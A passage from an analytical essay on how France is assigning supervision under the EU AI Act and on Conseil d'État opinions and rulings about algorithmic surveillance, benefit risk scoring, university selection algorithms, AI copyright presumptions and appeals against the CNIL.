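The CNIL therefore gets most of the uses that matter for public AI, including several that Article 74(8) did not reserve for it, such as education, employment and benefits. This is close to what the Conseil proposed, but the government gave the leading roles to other bodies. The Directorate-General for Enterprises (DGE), which is in charge of business policy, would handle strategy and represent France on the European AI board. According to Mondaq, the DGCCRF would coordinate the authorities' daily work and serve as the single point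 of contact under Article 70(2). The national cybersecurity agency and PEReN, the state's centre of expertise on digital platforms, would lend technical staff and skills to all the authorities.

This shared expertise is a sensible answer to the product-safety objection, since a small regulator could not easily hire its own AI engineers. The choice of coordinator is harder to defend, because the Conseil had wanted an independent authority to weigh innovation against rights, and the scheme gives the role to the ministry that promotes French business. Each authority would still make its own decisions, but the DGE would represent France when the European board discusses how to interpret the Act.

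The scheme would also bring back the problem of several regulators overseeing one system. Suppose the family benefits agency buys software that chats with claimants and assesses whether they qualify for a benefit. The DGCCRF and Arcom would check that claimants know they are talking to a machine. The CNIL would check the assessment under the AI Act and the use of personal data under the GDPR. If someone alleged that the software amounted to social scoring, the CNIL and the DGCCRF would share the case.

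Goodwin's *French Governance of the European Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025), a law firm's briefing for companies, calls fragmentation the most significant risk, because authorities may interpret the Act differently and businesses active in several sectors will have to deal with more than one authority. It also expects delays while each authority learns about AI. But the firm sees an advantage in regulators who know their industries well, and thinks the single point of contact could make things simpler.

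The published chart lists coordinators but gives no procedure for settling a dispute between two authorities. At European level, data protection authorities that disagree with the authority leading a case can impose a binding decision on it, and Denis knew of nine cases in which they had done so. The French scheme would benefit from a similar procedure, at least for the categories that two authorities share.

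### The Conseil d'État as a supervisor

The scheme would make the Conseil d'État, the Cour de cassation (the highest court for civil and criminal cases) and the Cour des comptes the market surveillance authorities for high-risk AI systems that judicial authorities use. The CNIL would supervise any other AI systems in the administration of justice. The chart does not show how the three institutions would divide the work, but presumably each would supervise its own branch, with the Conseil covering the administrative courts.

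Keeping outsiders away makes sense because an agency that could inspect or ban the software judges use to analyse cases might influence how they decide them. A supervisor under government control would be unacceptable in the administrative courts, where the state is often a party.

The Conseil manages these courts, wrote their rules on AI and pays for their new tools, so it would be checking systems that it had chosen or developed itself. If a litigant complained that a tool had misrepresented the law in their case, the complaint would go to the institution responsible for the tool, which might also hear the final appeal. The Conseil separates its judges from its advisers, and it would need to similarly separate the people who build AI tools from those who inspect them. Publishing the inspection reports would also help.

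The question is mostly theoretical for now, because the courts' charter excludes high-risk systems. If the Conseil relaxed that rule, it would both choose a high-risk system and supervise its use.

### Two bills and a later deadline

The AI Act gave countries until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. France published its scheme five weeks late, and the scheme still needed a law. The government planned to use a DADUE bill, which adapts French law to many EU texts at once. A draft of the bill named the AI authorities, but the government withdrew those provisions before submitting the bill to Parliament, according to *EU AI Act Implementation*. The article cites the news service Contexte, which attributed the delay to pressure from the deadlines for other EU laws.

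Ministers discussed the shortened bill on 10 November 2025. It did settle who would enforce some other EU laws, and would give Arcep, the telecoms regulator, new powers under the Data Act, the EU's regulation on access to data (Arcep, 2026). In February 2026, a Senate committee adopted 135 amendments, most of them to improve the drafting (Sénat, 2026).

Meanwhile, the EU changed the timetable. Most duties for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. The Sénat's *Omnibus numérique européen* describes hurried negotiations to postpone the duties before that date. The Commission had also identified late appointments of national authorities as an obstacle in its consultations, so delays like France's contributed to the change.

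*IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Wery, 2026) analyses the agreement reached in May, under which the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as policing, recruitment and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In the amending regulation, the Council of the EU (2026) and the Parliament also ask the Commission and national authorities to ensure their supervision does not overlap, a concern the Conseil had raised four years earlier.

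The postponement does not cover the Act's first prohibitions, which have applied since February 2025 and include a ban on software that infers employees' emotions at work. Until a law gives it powers under the AI Act, the CNIL can act against an employer who uses such software only under data protection law. That will often be enough, because the software analyses identifiable people, but the CNIL cannot impose the AI Act's higher fines.

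On 25 November 2026 the economy minister presented a new DADUE bill, as the Élysée's *Compte rendu du Conseil des ministres du 25 novembre 2026* (2026) records. It has 52 articles on subjects from foreign investment to environmental crime, and this time it covers the AI Act, according to actuEL Direction juridique's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain*. The official file, Vie publique's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne*, includes an impact study and the Conseil d'État's advisory opinion, which the government chose to make public. The Conseil has posted the opinion as *Avis sur un projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit*.

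The Conseil's position is awkward if the bill follows the 2025 scheme, because its advisers will have assessed a text that makes their own institution a regulator. Parliament can change the allocation of roles, for example by giving the CNIL the coordinating role or requiring the Conseil to set up an independent inspection unit. France also has to decide how far authorities may fine public bodies, which the AI Act leaves to each country. Without fines, a public body would have less to fear from breaking the rules than a company would.

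Parliament had still not adopted the first bill on 3 December 2026, nearly 13 months after ministers discussed it. If the second takes as long, it will become law in December 2027, when the duties for policing, recruitment and benefits systems begin to apply. The authorities would then have no time to recruit and train staff under their new powers before having to use them.

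## Opinions and rulings on algorithms and surveillance

France has not yet given its AI Act supervisors their powers, so most limits on public AI systems still come from older law, including the constitution, the GDPR, the French data protection act and the codes that govern policing and education. The Conseil d'État applies these texts when it advises on bills and judges disputes. It considers whether a legal text allows a system, whether the system is necessary and proportionate to its purpose, whether people control it, and whether those affected can learn how it works. It has been strictest about the need for a legal text.

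### Algorithmic video surveillance at the Paris Olympics

In late 2022 the government wanted to let AI systems analyse images from street cameras during large sporting, festive or cultural events. The software would alert a trained officer to situations defined in advance, such as a weapon, a suspicious parcel, a person in a closed area or a crowd moving the wrong way, and the officer would decide what to do.

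The Conseil d'État's *Avis sur un projet de loi relatif aux jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques*, opinion no. 406383 of 15 December 2022, first addressed the legal basis for algorithmic surveillance systems. These systems could affect privacy, freedom of movement and the freedom to demonstrate, and neither French nor EU law had specific rules for them. Parliament therefore had to authorise them and set the safeguards. The Conseil used the draft AI Act as a guide, as its 2022 study had recommended.

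The bill already prohibited facial recognition, any other use of biometric data and automatic links with other files. An alert alone could not justify a prosecution or a decision about a person. The Conseil proposed adding constant human supervision, in line with its principle of human primacy. It also wanted developers to guard against bias in the training data, keep automatic logs, test the software before use and provide a way to stop it immediately. The prefect, who represents the state locally, would have to give reasons for authorising the software for each event, and each authorisation could last a month at most.

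With these changes, the Conseil saw no constitutional objection to the experiment and expected it to make policing more effective, though it cited no trial results. It accepted the need for the software mainly because the cameras produce more images than people can watch.

The same opinion was stricter about a simpler measure, the government's proposal to let security staff from the railway company SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP watch all the camera images shown in state control rooms. The Conseil found this disproportionate and proposed limiting the staff to images from the immediate surroundings of stations and vehicles.

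La Quadrature du Net (2023), a digital rights association, published a submission in which five associations opposed the resulting law. The Conseil constitutionnel (2023), which checks whether laws comply with the constitution, allowed the experiment on condition that prefects withdraw an authorisation as soon as the reasons for it disappear. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 kept the ban on biometrics and the requirements for human supervision, logs, tests and a means of stopping the software. It ended the experiment on 31 March 2025, although the Conseil d'État had suggested June.

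A committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux, a former section president at the Conseil d'État, evaluated the experiment in early 2025. It found that the software was fairly good at detecting people in closed areas but much less reliable with abandoned objects. At SNCF, 62% of the 270 alerts for abandoned objects were false, and only 21 were useful, so staff checked about 13 alerts for each useful one. That may be acceptable when the object could be a bomb, but it does little to relieve overstretched officers, which was the main argument for the software.

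Parliament nevertheless tried to prolong the experiment until March 2027 through a law on transport security. The Conseil constitutionnel struck out the provision in April 2025 because it had too little to do with the original bill. Article 35 of a bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics then proposed extending the experiment until 31 December 2027. The Conseil d'État reviewed that bill in its *Avis sur un projet de loi relatif à l'organisation des jeux Olympiques* (2025). An amendment at the Assemblée nationale also used the experiment's safeguards as a model for proposed rules on algorithmic cameras in shops.

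### Nice and the missing legal basis

Some towns had started using such software before there was a law on it. La Quadrature du Net (2023) cites a press report from December 2019 that Marseille was about to connect software to some fifty cameras to spot fights and follow demonstrations. The CNIL had never heard of the project. La Quadrature du Net and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, went to court in January 2020, and more than three years later the case was on appeal.

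The Conseil d'État settled the main legal question in a case about an algorithm Nice used to detect vehicles parked illegally outside schools during opening hours and alert the municipal police. After an inspection in April 2023, the CNIL required the city to ask for its opinion. In May 2025, the CNIL concluded that the law did not permit the system, and Nice asked the Conseil to annul that part of the opinion. The city argued that the internal security code already allows cameras on public roads for purposes such as protecting public buildings and recording traffic offences, and that its software was not a high-risk system under the AI Act.

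In *Commune de Nice* (no. 506370, 30 January 2026), the Conseil d'État rejected both arguments. The code lets towns film public roads but does not mention algorithms, and the judges did not treat that omission as permission to analyse the images systematically and automatically. They found no other provision that allowed it. The system's category under the AI Act made no difference, because a system can fall outside the high-risk list and still need authorisation under national law.

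The reasoning applies well beyond parked cars, so any town that analyses street images in this way needs a specific law. But the judges did not rule that the software was disproportionate, so Parliament could still authorise it.

### Facial recognition in the police file

The Conseil has been more willing to accept systems that a legal text authorises. The police file TAJ (*traitement d'antécédents judiciaires*) contains records of suspects and victims, and a decree allows investigators to use facial recognition to compare an image with the suspects' photographs. La Quadrature du Net asked the government to repeal this provision and, when it did not, went to the Conseil d'État. The association argued that the comparison failed the legal test of absolute necessity for biometric data and that the safeguards were too weak.

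The Conseil dismissed the case on 26 April 2022 (no. 442364). It reasoned that the file covered several million suspects, so officers could not compare the photographs by hand. It also relied on the rules that allow only authorised staff to run a search, and only when they doubt someone's identity.

The size of the police file is a weak justification for facial recognition. By that reasoning, the more people the police record, the easier the technology is to justify, even though a larger file also exposes more people to a false match. A stricter test would have been how many investigations the tool had solved that other methods could not. The limits on its use are a better argument, because a match is only a lead that an investigator has to confirm. The ruling does not cover live facial recognition in the street.

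### Access to university selection algorithms

Before Parcoursup allocates places, each university ranks its own applicants, sometimes with software. The student union UNEF asked the Université des Antilles for the algorithms and source code it used for this ranking. In February 2019 the administrative court in Guadeloupe ordered the university to provide them.

On 12 June 2019 (nos. 427916 and 427919), the Conseil d'État overturned that decision. Parliament had made an exception in the education code to the public's general right to administrative documents, to protect the secrecy of the selection panels' discussions. Under this exception, only applicants, and not unions, can ask for information, and they receive the criteria and reasons applied in their own case.

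UNEF then challenged the exception itself, and the Conseil d'État referred the question to the Conseil constitutionnel. That court upheld the exception in April 2020, but required each institution to publish its criteria after the admissions round and disclose how far it had relied on algorithms.

An applicant can therefore find out why a university turned them down, but not whether its software puts pupils from certain schools at a disadvantage. That would require comparing many applications, which a union is better placed to do than a single applicant. Parliament is more responsible for this than the judges, who applied an exception whose purpose was fairly clear.

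### The family benefits agency's risk scores

The national family benefits agency (Cnaf) uses an algorithm to choose which benefit claimants to check. Every month it processes data on more than 32 million people and calculates more than 13 million scores, according to *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), a statement by the Syndicat des avocats de France, a lawyers' union that is one of the parties challenging the algorithm in court. A person's score rises if they have a low income, are unemployed, or receive minimum income support or a disability allowance.

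On 15 October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État to annul the agency's refusal to end the scoring (no. 498440). In a brief, La Quadrature du Net (2026) argues that the scoring breaks the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, uses personal data disproportionately, and discriminates directly as well as indirectly through seemingly neutral criteria.

The agency can answer that the score only selects a file, and that an inspector then decides whether the person has received too much money. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Cnaf's ethics committee saw a real risk that judges would treat its scores the same way if they largely determine the outcome, even when a person is involved. Much depends on whether an inspection alone affects people seriously enough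 for the score to count as such a decision. An inspection is hard to call a formality, since it can include a home visit and questions about whom the claimant lives with.

On proportionality, the committee noted that the Council of Europe has called for an end to such targeting since 2017. It mentioned random checks or a very rigorous justification as alternatives. Random checks would give the judges a useful comparison, since the scores hardly justify processing the data of 32 million people if checks based on them find only slightly more errors than random ones. If they find many more, the agency has a reason to use the scores, but it must still show that it could not get similar results without the criteria that penalise disabled people.

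Cnaf published the source code of its current model on 15 January 2026, during the case, after earlier refusing to do so, according to La Quadrature du Net. The association also obtained a 2025 internal study that, by its account, recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects. Cnaf has used a new model since January 2026, so the judges also have to consider whether it corrects the faults of the old one.

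According to La Quadrature du Net, the Conseil told the claimants in early 2026 that the written phase would close at the end of the month, and they were expecting a hearing. The claimants want the Conseil to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which would take longer but produce an answer for all member states.

In November 2026, La Quadrature du Net (2026) also challenged the agreements under which the police and benefits agencies exchange information. It objects that the police can have a claimant checked on mere suspicion, which happens several thousand times a year.

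### The Darcos bill on AI and copyright

Authors who suspect that a company trained an AI model on their books have a similar problem proving it, because only the company knows what data it used. A bill by Senator Laure Darcos would require courts to presume that a provider used a protected work if a clue makes this likely, unless the provider proves otherwise.

The president of the Senate asked the Conseil d'État for an opinion on a copyright bill. In its *Avis sur une proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'exploitation* (2026), no. 410652 of 19 March, the Conseil found no obstacle to the bill in the constitution or in EU law. EU law defines copyright but generally leaves each country to decide how people prove their claims in court, and the bill changes only the rules of proof.

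The Conseil also considered the presumption fair to AI companies. It concerns only the use of a work, not whether that use was illegal. If a chatbot reproduced a page of a novel almost word for word, the novelist could present the page as a clue, and the company would have to show that it had not used the book. If it failed, it could still rely on the EU exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for that purpose unless the rights holder has objected in an appropriate way. The judge could appoint an expert and protect trade secrets.

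The Conseil suggested limiting the presumption to civil cases, replacing "exploited" with "used", and covering providers of models as well as of complete systems. The wording the Senate passed unanimously in April, quoted in Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026), includes all three changes. The Senate also used the opinion to answer claims that the bill was unconstitutional.

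It did not persuade everyone in the Assemblée nationale. *Amendement N°AC4* (Bothorel, 2026) proposed deleting the bill's only article, using arguments from the national bar council, including that EU law already harmonises the field. A committee adopted a compromise amendment on 18 November 2026 (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*). The far-right Rassemblement national then tabled a series of amendments, which Burnod (2026), in *PPL Darcos*, described as an attempt to slow the bill down. On 19 November the Assemblée ran out of time before reaching the bill and did not vote on it.

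### Appeals against the CNIL

Appeals against the CNIL's penalties go directly to the Conseil d'État, which can cancel a fine or change its amount. In 2019, for example, it reduced a fine on the optician chain Optical Center from €250,000 to €200,000.

The best-known case concerns cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's device. In December 2020 the CNIL fined Google LLC €60 million and Google Ireland €40 million. Google argued that, under the GDPR, the Irish regulator should have handled the case. On 28 January 2022 (no. 449209), the Conseil held that the cookie rules come from a separate EU directive, which lets each national authority act on its own territory. It found that anyone who opened google.fr automatically received seven cookies, four of which served only for advertising, and that Google had neither explained them properly nor obtained consent. It also found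 the €100 million total proportionate, given Google's share of more than 90% of the French search market and its large advertising profits.

Companies can also challenge the CNIL's guidelines before it fines anyone. In 2019, the CNIL's guidelines barred websites from refusing access to visitors who reject cookies. On 19 June 2020 (no. 434684), the Conseil annulled this rule because guidelines cannot create a general ban that the law does not contain, but it upheld most of the rest. The CNIL's opinions can also be challenged in court, as in the Nice case, which the CNIL won.

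On 13 February 2026, in a case brought by the company Gers and others, the Conseil d'État (2026) held that data in which codes replace names count as anonymous only if the risk of identifying someone is insignificant. The ruling is not specifically about AI, but it matters to developers who train models on personal records, because they cannot avoid the GDPR simply by removing patients' names from medical files.

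Fines under the AI Act for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €70 million, compared with €40 million under the GDPR. If the CNIL imposes such a fine, the company will probably be able to appeal directly to the Conseil, which is likely to examine the regulator's powers, the facts and the amount, as it did with Google. Challenges to DGCCRF fines normally go to a local administrative court first and reach the Conseil only after an appeal. Two companies that broke the same rule could therefore wait very different lengths of time for a final ruling. Parliament could prevent this by using the new DADUE bill, on which the Conseil has already advised, to send all these cases to one court.

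### The criticism of deference

Rights groups accuse the Conseil of being too lenient with the state. La Quadrature du Net made this criticism most forcefully after a ruling of 21 April 2021 on telephone and internet records. The EU's Court of Justice had prohibited countries from making operators keep everyone's records, except during a serious threat to national security. The Conseil found that France faced such a threat and allowed the practice to continue to protect national security. La Quadrature saw the ruling as lasting approval of mass surveillance. But the Conseil also ordered the government to review the threat regularly and to strengthen independent control over the intelligence services' access to the data.

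The TAJ ruling supports the criticism more clearly, because the judges accepted the state's claim of necessity without asking for much evidence. The Olympics opinion has the same weakness.

The Conseil d'État has also ruled against public authorities in surveillance cases. In May 2020 it ordered the state to stop using drones to enforce the Covid lockdown in Paris, because no text authorised the processing of the images. The police then added software that blurred people automatically. In December 2020 the Conseil ordered them to stop using drones to monitor demonstrations, noting that the drones still captured identifiable images before the software blurred them. It also doubted that the police needed drones for this purpose. The city of Nice also lost its case for lack of a legal basis, even though its system only detected badly parked cars.

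The rights groups are therefore right about proportionality more often than about legal basis. Their victories can also be short-lived, because the government can ask Parliament for the missing law. It did so for drones, which Parliament authorised in January 2022. The Conseil advises on such bills, so its scrutiny at that stage matters as much as the earlier ruling. The case on benefit scores is a harder test than Nice, because the agency clearly may check claims and the dispute is mainly about how it chooses whom to check.
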